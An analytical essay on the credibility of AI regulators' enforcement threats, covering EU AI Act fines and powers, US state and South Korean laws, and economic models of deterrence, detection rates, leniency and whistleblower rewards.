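# What Makes an AI Regulator's Enforcement Threat Credible to Firms

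## Enforcement threats and the regulators that now make them over AI

The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products) up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue. Christoph (2026) estimates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The power to impose these fines took effect on 2 August 2026. In a notice about that date, the Commission told developers that "in one important way, nothing changes in August": its staff would continue the past year's technical talks with them, and might turn to fines and other formal powers where talks were not enough. A developer deciding how much to spend on compliance has to weigh the maximum fine against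 this notice. Alphabet's managers may expect to pay only a small fraction of the maximum, or nothing, if they break a rule.

An enforcement threat is a regulator's stated or implied promise to impose a cost on a firm that breaks a rule. The threat is credible if the firm believes it strongly enough to change what it does. The maximum fine in the statute is only one influence on that belief. The belief is usually expressed as an expected penalty, which is the cost of a violation to the firm multiplied by the chance that the regulator finds it, pursues it, wins in court and collects. That cost can exceed the fine. A firm's market value sometimes falls after a penalty by more than the fine and legal bills can explain, and the excess is the reputational loss.

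A penalty can deter both the firm that paid it (specific deterrence) and other firms (general deterrence). Christoph claims that enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had a general deterrent effect. Within months of the Act's main duties taking effect in 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and then against TikTok, Meta and others. It fined none of them in the first year, yet Christoph writes that platforms which might have treated compliance as a formality "recalibrated" once they saw the Commission asking for information and publishing preliminary findings. This is plausible, but Christoph gives no measurements of what the platforms changed.

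### Agencies with a longer record

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, has had its formal powers only since August 2026, so evidence on how firms respond to penalties must come mostly from older agencies.

Data protection authorities are the national bodies that enforce privacy law, which in the EU means the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Most can fine a firm without going to court first, though the firm can appeal to one. The maximum fine for the most serious infringements is €20 million or 4% of the firm's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority where it has its main European base takes the lead, so the Irish authority handles many of the largest cases against American technology companies.

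Financial regulators oversee banks, brokers and listed companies. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority sets its own fines, with no statutory upper limit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission bases its penalties on a statutory amount per violation, or on the violator's gain if that is larger, and often has to go to court to obtain them. Many financial regulators also grant the licences that firms need to do business and can revoke them.

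Competition agencies pursue cartels and the abuse of market power. The European Commission, in its role as a competition agency, can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The US Department of Justice prosecutes cartels as crimes, and managers can go to prison. Both run leniency programmes, which reduce or cancel the fine for a cartel member that reports the cartel. The Commission now also has the power to fine AI developers, who can look at its record in competition cases to judge how it might use that power.

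### What the Commission can do to a model developer

The AI Act calls the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market the "provider". The Commission has three escalating powers over providers of general-purpose models.

Enforcement starts with a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act (European Commission online edition), the Commission can demand the technical documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. Each request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A provider may have its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they send.

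If the documents do not settle the matter, the AI Office can test the model itself. Article 92 of the Act also permits an evaluation to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models. An alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can trigger such an evaluation. The Commission may request access to the model through an API, which lets outside software send it queries, or through other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint outside experts to do the testing.

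The Commission may then request corrective measures. Under its text of Article 93, it may ask a provider to come into compliance, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, a provider that ignores one faces the same maximum fine as a provider that breaks the Act outright.

Article 93 has an odd gap. Its compliance clause cites Articles 53 and 54, which set duties for general-purpose models in general, but omits Article 55, which sets extra duties for models with systemic risk. The obvious route for those models is the mitigation clause, which applies only where an evaluation has already raised a "serious and substantiated concern". On a literal reading, the Commission can fine a breach of Article 55 straight away, but has to evaluate the model before it can demand that the provider mitigate the risk.

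The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before using any of these powers. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during a dialogue about corrective measures, the Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies offer remedies to end an investigation without a formal finding against them.

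The fines themselves are in the European Commission's text of Article 101, which includes the amendments in force since 27 July 2026. The ceiling is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage takes over once turnover passes €500 million. It covers four failures:

- breaking the Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models
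- failing to comply with a request for documents or information, or answering it falsely or incompletely
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- refusing access to a model for an evaluation

In each case the Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

Christoph's otherwise careful essay on these powers gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that fail to comply with information requests or deny access to a model. Article 101 contains no such tier. For a company of Alphabet's size, the lower maximum would be roughly €3 billion instead of €9 billion, which would give a provider with a serious violation to hide a reason to stonewall. Under the actual text, stonewalling does not reduce the maximum fine.

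A provider's commitments can lower its fine, because the Commission must take them into account. These include commitments made in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have signed. The Court of Justice of the European Union can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

Duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market by the earlier date generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini reminded its clients the day after the powers took effect. The threat of enforcement therefore does not yet apply to some older models.

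### AI systems, and the ceilings in Article 99

The AI Act distinguishes a model, such as a language model, from a system that uses it, such as a chatbot. Article 99 sets three ceilings on fines for systems, as shown in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. The highest, 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, is for banned practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine of these, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases and, from December 2026, apps that generate non-consensual intimate images. Most other breaches carry fines of up to 3% or €15 million. Misleading an authority that has asked for information carries a fine of up to 1% or €7.5 million, which is probably the source of the figure in Christoph's essay.

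Large firms face the higher of the two amounts, and small and medium-sized firms the lower. A start-up with €20 million in turnover therefore faces at most €1.4 million for a banned practice. Article 101, which covers providers of general-purpose models, has no lower cap for smaller firms. If the same start-up provided such a model, it could be fined up to €15 million, three quarters of a year's revenue, although the Commission would have to keep the fine proportionate.

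National authorities enforce the rules for most systems, but they have been slow to take shape. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries out of 27 in March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The delay now matters less for the largest developers, because an amending law of July 2026 moved many of their products to the AI Office. Under the European Commission's current text of Article 75, the Office alone supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include financial institutions and law enforcement.

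The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave the AI Office stronger tools over these systems than Articles 91 to 93 give it over models. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can recover the full cost of an investigation from a firm that broke the rules, and it can fine a firm up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the firm refuses to comply. A company with €36.5 billion in yearly turnover, or €100 million a day, could owe up to €5 million for each day of refusal. The Office must publish its decisions with the firm's name and the penalty.

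Judged by the maximum fines alone, a firm in trouble does better to mislead the AI Office than to refuse it information. Defying a formal order for information about a system risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover, plus a daily penalty, while giving a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 1%.

The AI Act applies to AI systems in stages. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, on ai-act-law.eu, dates the Article 99 penalties from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) puts the start of actual enforcement a year later. That enforcement covers the bans and the duty to label AI-generated content. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

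### California, New York and South Korea

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Developers of the most powerful models must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The penalty section, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), applies to large developers that fail to publish or send in a required document, make false statements, leave incidents unreported or do not follow their own published frameworks.

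The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. A California Legislature analysis lists this cut alongside other amendments that narrowed the bill, including an exemption for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's Attorney General enforces the penalty, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), and has to sue to obtain it. The Commission has an easier task because it can impose a fine itself after hearing the provider, which then has to go to court to overturn it.

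New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the negotiations lowered the fines but kept a duty to report incidents within 72 hours. According to Hochul's office, the maximum fine is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had passed a bill with maximums of $10 million and $30 million, so both states cut their maximum fines to a tenth before their laws were final.

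It is less clear from published accounts who will enforce the New York law. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026), written before the final amendments, reported that the Attorney General would handle enforcement and a new office in the Department of Financial Services would handle oversight. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the department has broad enforcement authority and the power to write rules. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so developers can use that record to guess how it might act.

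South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate companies and order them to correct or stop a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for fines. That sum is little threat to a large developer, so if the law changes what such a company does, the orders are a more likely reason than the fines.

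The United States had no federal law of this kind in early December 2026, though bills before Congress proposed a federal regulator for the most advanced AI.

| Body | Main powers | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (AI Office), over general-purpose models | Demand information, test models, require changes or withdrawal | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |
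| AI Office, over systems built on the provider's own model or part of very large platforms | Inspect premises, order changes, bind firms to commitments | 7% or €35 million for banned practices, 3% or €15 million for most other breaches; daily penalties up to 5% of daily turnover | 2 August 2026 |
| National authorities in the EU, over most other systems | Demand documents, evaluate systems, order changes | Same Article 99 ceilings for fines | 2 August 2026 |
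| California Attorney General | Sue for civil penalties | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | Write rules, oversee developers, seek civil penalties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | Investigate, order corrections | 30 million won | 22 January 2026, with fines on hold for at least a year |

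Of these penalty ceilings, only the European ones rise with a firm's revenue. The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over that threshold and 0.002% for a company with $50 billion. A European fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion for the larger company, and California's Attorney General would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to reach the same sum.

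## The expected cost of breaking a rule

Under the AI Act, a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue faces a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. The expected penalty is smaller, because the developer might never have to pay and any payment would come later. Its managers would weigh that smaller sum against the gain from breaking the rule.

Most economic work on this calculation starts from Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of his 1968 article. Becker treated crime as an ordinary choice, in which people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time and money. The state can change that comparison through the probability of conviction, p, and the punishment, f. If offenders care only about the average outcome, the deterrent is p multiplied by f. In an example from Stigler (1974), *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, a $1,000 fine with a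 one in ten chance of conviction is an expected punishment of $100.

Becker meant the model to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery. It arguably suits companies better than robbers, since companies employ people to calculate expected costs.

### The calculation for a firm

Becker's p combines several events that a regulated firm can consider one at a time. Once they are separate, a firm that cares only about money complies when

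G < d × a × (s × F / (1 + r)ᵗ + L)

where

- G is what the firm gains from the violation
- d is the chance that the regulator detects it
- a is the chance that the regulator, having detected it, pursues the firm
- s is the chance that the fine, once imposed, survives appeal and the regulator collects it
- F is the fine
- t is the number of years between the violation and payment
- r is the discount rate, meaning the yearly return the firm could earn by keeping the money
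- L is everything else the firm loses once the regulator pursues it, such as legal fees and customers

The probabilities multiply because each assumes that the previous step has happened. The formula divides by (1 + r)ᵗ because a fine due in five years costs less than the same fine due today. Stigler's professional criminal also works in present values. Neither s nor t reduces L, because customers may leave when the case becomes public, even if the firm later wins it.

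Suppose, for illustration, that a violation has a 50% chance of being detected, a 50% chance of being pursued if detected, and a 60% chance of leading to a fine that holds up and is paid if pursued. The firm then has a 15% chance of paying. Suppose also that it would pay after five years, that the discount rate is 10%, and that it has no other losses. A $1.5 billion fine would have a present value of $931 million and an expected cost of about $140 million, which is roughly one day's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. A $1 million penalty, the maximum in California, would have an expected cost of about $93,000.

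| Assumptions | Expected cost of a $1.5 billion fine | Expected cost of a $1 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $140 million | $93,000 |
| Detection rises from 50% to 90% | $251 million | $168,000 |
| The fine doubles | $279 million | $186,000 |
| The firm pays immediately | $225 million | $150,000 |
| All three changes | $810 million | $540,000 |

Doubling the fine raises the expected cost more here than raising detection to 90%, but only because it is the larger percentage change. When L is zero, a 10% increase in any one of d, a, s or F has the same effect. The four differ in how far they can rise. A regulator that already detects half of all violations can at most double d, while one that detects 5% could in principle raise it twentyfold.

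The example also assumes that the Commission imposes the largest fine the law allows. That maximum can change, because the Act bases it on turnover in the preceding financial year. If the Commission takes this to mean the year before its decision, a developer whose revenue doubles during the investigation faces double the maximum fine. If a company's revenue grows faster than its discount rate, a slow investigation could raise the present value of the maximum fine.

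The gain, G, is profit or competitive advantage, not revenue. If a model brings in $1 billion and costs $700 million to run, the profit is $300 million, and G is only the part of that profit the firm would not have earned by complying. Money saved on compliance adds to G, and any increased risk of accidents that would hurt the firm itself reduces it. Comparing a fine with a day's revenue therefore shows how easily a company could pay, but not whether the fine deters. An expected penalty of $93,000 is enough to deter a violation that saves $50,000 in staff time.

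A firm also has to consider whether it could be fined even if it obeys the rule. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, point out that wrongful fines weaken deterrence just as wrongful acquittals do, because a firm compares its prospects if it complies with its prospects if it does not. If a compliant developer in the example still had a 5% chance of paying the $1.5 billion, breaking the rule would add only ten percentage points to its risk, and the expected cost of the violation would fall from $140 million to $93 million. This could matter for the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, where a careful developer and the AI Office may disagree in good faith about what is enough.

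The same calculation gives how low the fine must be for a firm to turn itself in. Polinsky and Shavell note that a regulator can induce a firm to confess by setting the fine for self-reporting just below the expected fine for staying silent. In the example, that means a fine of less than $140 million, a reduction of more than 90%. Halving the fine would not induce a developer to come forward unless confessing also spared it other losses.

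### Becker's case for rare, very large fines

If deterrence depends only on the probability of a fine multiplied by its size, a regulator can spend more or less to achieve the same deterrence. A 50% chance of paying $300 million and a 10% chance of paying $1.5 billion both have an expected cost of $150 million, but a regulator needs far fewer investigators to produce the 10% chance. Becker concluded that when offenders are indifferent to risk, society loses least if the probability of punishment is close to zero and the punishment is large enough to make up for it. When offenders dislike risk, the case for rare but severe punishment is stronger, because the uncertainty itself also deters them. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished those few severely.

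Polinsky and Shavell first hold the probability of a fine fixed. The best fine is then the harm divided by that probability, so that the expected fine equals the harm. In the example above, a violation that does $100 million of harm would call for a fine of $667 million, or $1.07 billion after allowing for the five-year delay. When the regulator can also choose the probability, they find, like Becker, that it should set the fine as high as possible and save on detection. It should even tolerate some violations, because in the last few it could prevent, the offender's gain is almost as large as the harm, and preventing them is not worth the cost of the inspectors.

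Setting the expected penalty equal to the harm treats an offender's profit as a benefit to society. On that view, a developer that gains $120 million by causing $100 million of harm should break the rule and pay the penalty. Stigler doubted that society places any value on what criminals gain, and legislators who ban an AI practice presumably do not mean to let firms engage in it for a fee. If the aim is compliance, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain, even when the harm is small.

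Stigler's main objection to very large fines for every offence was that they remove the reason to stop at a small one. If a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, he might as well steal $5,000. Economists call the extra deterrence against the worse offence marginal deterrence. This matters for Article 101 of the AI Act, which sets the same 3% ceiling for an unanswered request for documents and a serious failure to control systemic risk. If the Commission fined every breach at the ceiling, a developer that had already ignored a request might have nothing more to lose by neglecting the risk. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it should be able to avoid this. If it does, the fine for an ordinary breach will be well below 3%, and the expected cost of that breach will be well below $140 million.

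Polinsky and Shavell add that one inspection often uncovers several kinds of violation. The regulator then cannot choose a separate detection rate for each kind, so the fines have to rise with the harm. Polinsky and Shavell also find that the best fine may be well below the maximum if offenders dislike risk, or if the public considers a huge fine for a minor offence unfair. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) shows that when offenders differ in wealth, the best fine is generally less than the wealth of the richest offenders, and may be less than the wealth of most.

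A separate objection is that people respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size. Judges held this view when Becker wrote, but he pointed out that in the model it is true only of offenders who like risk. He cited estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States that fitted that pattern. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) apply the same view to AI in *Mapping AI Policy*. They write that certainty matters "far more" than severity, and infer that governments may do better to invest in monitoring than to raise statutory penalties. For this they cite a review of research on crime, and it is not obvious that companies respond to risk in the same way as individual offenders.

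A better reason to expect the pattern in companies doesn't depend on a taste for risk. A higher chance of detection raises the expected cost of the fine and of all the other losses, while a higher fine raises only the expected cost of the fine. Suppose the other losses, L, are $500 million in the example instead of zero, so the expected cost of the violation is $265 million. Raising the fine by 80% increases that to $376 million, while raising the chance of detection by 80% increases it to $476 million. How much this matters in practice depends on how large the other losses are.

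### Harm larger than the firm

A fine cannot take more than the firm has. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets, for example, might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses because the utility itself can lose no more than $100 million. In Shavell's model, if the law makes injurers pay whenever they cause harm, those with very few assets take no care, and the level of care rises with assets.

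A start-up with €5 million left in the bank could owe up to €15 million under the AI Act for breaching the rules on general-purpose models, but the amount above €5 million is no extra threat because the firm can't pay it. Firms can also deliberately limit how much they are able to pay. Polinsky and Shavell mention transfers of assets to related legal entities, and a group could do much the same by placing a risky model in a thinly funded subsidiary, unless the regulator could collect from the parent.

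The largest developers could pay a 3% fine, but they may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose that skipping a precaution creates a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. A developer with $100 billion in assets that had to compensate the victims could pay for at most a tenth of the damage, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It would then refuse to spend $200 million on the precaution, even though the precaution is worth $1 billion to everyone else.

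This is easier if the regulator fines a firm for skipping the precaution instead of waiting for the disaster. Polinsky and Shavell note that such a fine can be much smaller because it has to match only the expected harm, so the firm is more likely to be able to pay it. The AI Act's fines are of this kind. But a $1 billion fine is enough only if the regulator always catches the violation and collects at once. With the odds and the delay in the worked example, the fine would have to be $10.7 billion, about seven times the Act's maximum for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

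Shavell goes through several remedies and finds a weakness in each:

- **Compulsory insurance** makes the firm pay for the whole expected harm through its premiums. It leads to proper care only if insurers can see how careful the firm is. If they cannot, a fully insured firm has no reason to take any care, which is worse than having no insurance. An insurer of AI developers would have to judge the safety of a model that the developer itself may not fully understand.
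- **A minimum level of assets** keeps out firms that could not pay for a disaster. It also keeps out firms that would gladly pay for the expected harm, which may be far smaller. In AI it would favour the largest companies.
- **Direct safety rules** require precautions before the activity starts, so they do not depend on what the firm could pay afterwards. They are only as good as the regulator's knowledge of which precautions work.
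- **Criminal penalties** reach people whose assets are too small for fines to matter, though prison is expensive for society.

Shavell (2005) later returned to the asset and insurance requirements in a separate model. It again starts from the finding that people who cannot pay for the harm they might cause engage in risky activities too often.

### The people who make the decision

The formula treats the firm as one decision-maker, but managers make the decisions and shareholders pay most of the fine. A manager might own 0.1% of the developer in the worked example and be due a $1 million bonus if a model launches on time. The company's expected cost of breaking the rule is $140 million, but the manager's share is only $140,000. The manager may also have left by the time the fine falls due, five years later.

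Shareholders have reason to stop managers from taking risks that could get the firm fined. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a firm facing an expected fine equal to the harm will write contracts and monitor its staff so that they take the harm into account. It could, for example, hold back a manager's bonus until the risk of a fine has passed. But an employer can impose only financial penalties, and a manager's savings may be far smaller than the damage. Polinsky and Shavell therefore suggest that prison sentences for individuals may have a role, even where the firm can pay its fine in full. Managers who fear for their jobs may also avoid risks that shareholders would take.

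Managers have to guess at the probabilities. Polinsky and Shavell stress that behaviour depends on the perceived chance and size of a penalty, and that people may take some time to notice when a regulator hires more inspectors. If the true chance of detection in the example is 50% but the managers believe it is 10%, they put the expected cost at $28 million instead of $140 million. They will then commit violations that lose the company money on average. Such mistakes are likely when a regulator has had its powers for only a few months, because there are few past cases to estimate from. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that well-publicised enforcement may matter more for the certainty it conveys to others than for its effect on the defendant.

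A firm can also underestimate its risk of detection by considering each violation separately. Stigler gives the chance of at least one detection in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of detection each time. A developer that skips the same test on five releases, with a 10% chance of detection each time, has a 41% chance of being caught at least once. Stigler adds that the agency learns an offender's habits, so each detection makes the next more likely. This gives offenders a reason to commit a few large offences rather than many small ones. For an AI developer, that would mean following the rules on routine updates and breaking them for its most important release.

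### What a developer gains by releasing early

For many of the AI Act's duties, G is small. Writing technical documentation takes staff time, and skipping it probably wins no customers, so a modest expected penalty should be enough to make firms comply. Duties that could delay or prevent a release are much harder to enforce with fines, because they can cost the developer far more.

Suppose a new model would raise the $50 billion developer's revenue by 10%, and 40% of the increase is profit. Each day of earlier release is then worth about $5.5 million. If the expected penalty for skipping a required safety test is $140 million, skipping it is profitable when it brings the release forward by more than 25 days. A developer that makes no profit on the model may still gain from releasing it earlier, since customers who build their products on it may be slow to switch to a rival.

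Competition makes the temptation stronger. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that it can lead developers to cut safety spending that brings no market advantage. For example, two developers are due to release at the same time, and each would gain $300 million by releasing a month before the other and lose $300 million by releasing a month later. Skipping a test saves a month, so it gains a developer $300 million if its rival runs the test and avoids a $300 million loss if its rival skips it. The gain from skipping, G, is $300 million either way, which exceeds the expected penalty of $140 million, so both developers skip the test. They still release at the same time, so neither gains a lead, and each has taken on the expected penalty.

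If the expected penalty were above $300 million, both developers would run the test and still release at the same time. Both would be better off, leaving aside the cost of the test. So even a selfish developer can have reason to want tougher enforcement, if the regulator can reach all of the developer's serious competitors and they believe the threat.

These sums assume that a month's lead is worth a month's profit. Some developers may value it far more. If managers see a 1% chance that the month will decide who dominates a market worth $500 billion, they should value it at $5 billion. Even a certain and immediate fine of $1.5 billion would not outweigh that. An order to withdraw the model might deter them, because a developer that expects to lose the model within weeks of release has much less to gain by releasing it early.

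## How violations are found

The 50% chance of detection in the previous section's example was an assumption. A real figure is hard to get because it depends on how many violations the regulator missed, and its files hold only the ones it found. Economists have tried to estimate the chance of detection for price-fixing cartels and corporate fraud. AI law has too few cases for a similar estimate, so these older ones have to serve as a guide.

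### Estimates from cartels and corporate fraud

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, used the duration of past cartels to estimate that US federal authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of indicting a price-fixing cartel in a given year. Their model assumes that new cartels form at random, that each faces the same constant risk of ending, and that a cartel ends only when the authorities catch it. Under these assumptions, if cartels last six to seven years on average, about 15% of them are caught each year. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, applied the method to the European Commission's convictions since 1969 and found a yearly chance of 12.9% to 13.3%. García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019), in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, found 10.7% for Spain.

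These samples contain only cartels that were caught (184 convictions in Bryant and Eckard, 86 in Combe and colleagues), and cartels that escaped may have lasted longer. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration*, show that if every cartel runs the same risks, the convicted ones last as long on average as all cartels do. The sample is biased if risks differ between cartels, but Harrington and Wei find that bias modest.

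Harrington and Wei identify a more serious problem. Cartels also collapse on their own, but the older model counts every ending as a detection. They estimate that a cartel has a 17% chance each year of collapsing, being discovered or both. That estimate is consistent with no cartel ever collapsing and the authorities eventually catching them all. It is also consistent with 12% collapsing each year and the authorities catching about 6% of the rest. In that second case, fewer than a third of cartels would ever be discovered, assuming the authorities never find one after it collapses. The average cartel lasts just under six years in both cases, so researchers cannot tell from data on duration which is true. The 13% to 17% range is therefore an upper limit on the yearly chance of detection, and it does not show how many cartels escape.

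This uncertainty greatly affects how large a fine must be to deter firms. In a model that García-Verdugo and colleagues describe, a fine deters a cartel if it is at least the yearly illegal profit divided by the yearly chance of detection. That is about seven years' profit if the chance is 15%, and about 17 years' profit if it is 6%. García-Verdugo and colleagues suggest that firms may go by the 15% figure anyway, since it is the one they can estimate.

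The economist Peter Ormosi borrowed an alternative method from ecology. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many turn up in a later catch. Ormosi treated firms convicted of price fixing as the marked animals and used repeat convictions to estimate the yearly chance of detection in the EU. His estimates for 1985 to 2009 were mostly between 10% and 20%. These too are upper limits, because they rely on firms that the European Commission caught at least once.

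Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to observe frauds that would normally have stayed hidden. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001, when the scandal at its client Enron brought it down. Its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for fraud, as did journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls). The study counts frauds that began before the scandal and surfaced after it, among former Andersen clients and among other companies. Suppose frauds surfaced at 3% of the former clients and 1% of the others. If both groups had the same rate of fraud, and the extra scrutiny exposed every case, then normal scrutiny catches one fraud in three.

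The detection rate estimated from the actual data was almost the same, 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Dyck and colleagues infer that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year. They checked the assumption of equal honesty with eight measures of misconduct, and Andersen's clients did no worse on any of them. The assumption that the new auditors and journalists caught every fraud is weaker, and if they missed some, the true detection rate is below a third. The estimate also varies with the type of misconduct, from 29% for frauds that auditors uncovered to 52% for cases in the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) accounting enforcement releases. These are alleged frauds, since the companies settled before a court could rule on intent.

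Lowering the chance of detection from 50% to a third cuts the expected cost of the $1.5 billion fine in the earlier example from $140 million to $93 million. The cartel figures are harder to apply here because they are yearly. At 15% a year, the authorities have a 62% chance of catching a violation that lasts six years but only an 8% chance of catching one that lasts six months. A developer may sell a model for only that long before replacing it, though the AI Office can still find a violation after it has ended if the evidence survives. The one-in-three figure may be too high for violations inside the lab, because few outsiders can examine a developer's safety tests, while auditors, short sellers and shareholders' lawyers all examine a listed company's accounts.

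### Leniency and the race to confess

Leniency programmes give full immunity only to the first cartel member to confess, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. The US programme began in 1978 but drew only about one application a year for its first 15 years. In 1993 the government made the terms clearer and more generous, and the application rate rose nearly twentyfold, according to the Department of Justice.

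An increase in confessions could come from an increase in cartels rather than better detection. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) tests whether leniency for firms that confess improves detection and deterrence, using every US cartel charge over 20 years. If leniency improves detection, the number of cartels discovered should rise at first as existing ones are exposed. If it also deters firms from forming new cartels, the number should later fall because there are fewer to find. The results fit this pattern, but the evidence is indirect because nobody observed the cartels that firms decided not to form.

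In Europe, firms apply for leniency more slowly than the theory implies. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, examined 338 leniency applications in Commission decisions from 1996 to 2014. Within a cartel, an average of 32 weeks passed between successive applications. Firms filed 184 of the applications, or 54%, after the Commission had already opened an investigation. These late applications may have helped the Commission prove its cases, but it didn't learn of the cartels from them.

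The terms of a leniency offer affect whether firms come forward early. In February 2002 the European Commission began guaranteeing full immunity to the first firm to provide evidence before an investigation. Before then, it had received an early application in 24% of the cartels it detected. Afterwards that share nearly tripled. Zhou found that the reform raised the rate of applications before an investigation but had no effect once an investigation was open.

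Leniency works only if firms fear that the authorities will find the cartel some other way. Zhou cites a model of Harrington's in which cartel members never confess if the chance of detection is low, and all rush to confess if it is high. Recent history is consistent with this. Leniency applications in OECD member countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021 (OECD, *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes*, 2023). Over roughly the same period, the average number of cartel investigations that an authority opened on its own initiative fell from 14.7 a year to 7.1, according to OECD figures. Both have since risen, and applications reached 383 in 2023, the most since 2016 (OECD, 2025). The two declines may have a common cause, so they do not prove that fewer investigations led to fewer confessions.

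Confessing first to a cartel can spare a firm a very large fine. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* reports that the firm that confessed first to a cartel in car starter batteries avoided a fine of $1.13 billion in 2025. In return, the firm gave up its share of the cartel's future profits.

### Paying whistleblowers

Employees often know as much about a firm's violations as the firm does, and they have less reason to hide them because they do not pay its fines. The SEC's whistleblower programme, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, pays people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. They receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. By September 2024 the SEC had paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion.

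The clearest evidence that rewards have an effect beyond that of leniency comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2009) had participants play firms that could form cartels under different rules. Leniency led to fewer cartels, but those that still formed were more stable. When the experimenters also paid for reports, prices fell. However, participants had little at stake and did not risk their careers.

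That risk is one weakness of reward programmes. The money arrives only if the agency wins and collects, perhaps years after the employee has left the industry. The employee also has to recognise the violation, which is easier for a forged invoice than for a safety test that was too weak. Many staff at AI companies also own shares, which gives them a financial reason not to report. If reporting caused a scandal that cut the share price by a fifth, an engineer with $10 million in company stock would lose $2 million. A reward as large as the SEC's could cover that loss. The AI Office has a secure channel for whistleblowers but pays no rewards.

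### Complaints and inspections

Complaints let a regulator find violations with little effort, because other people detect them. They work when the victim can see the harm and knows who caused it. But a company that buys from a cartel sees only the price and may never suspect collusion.

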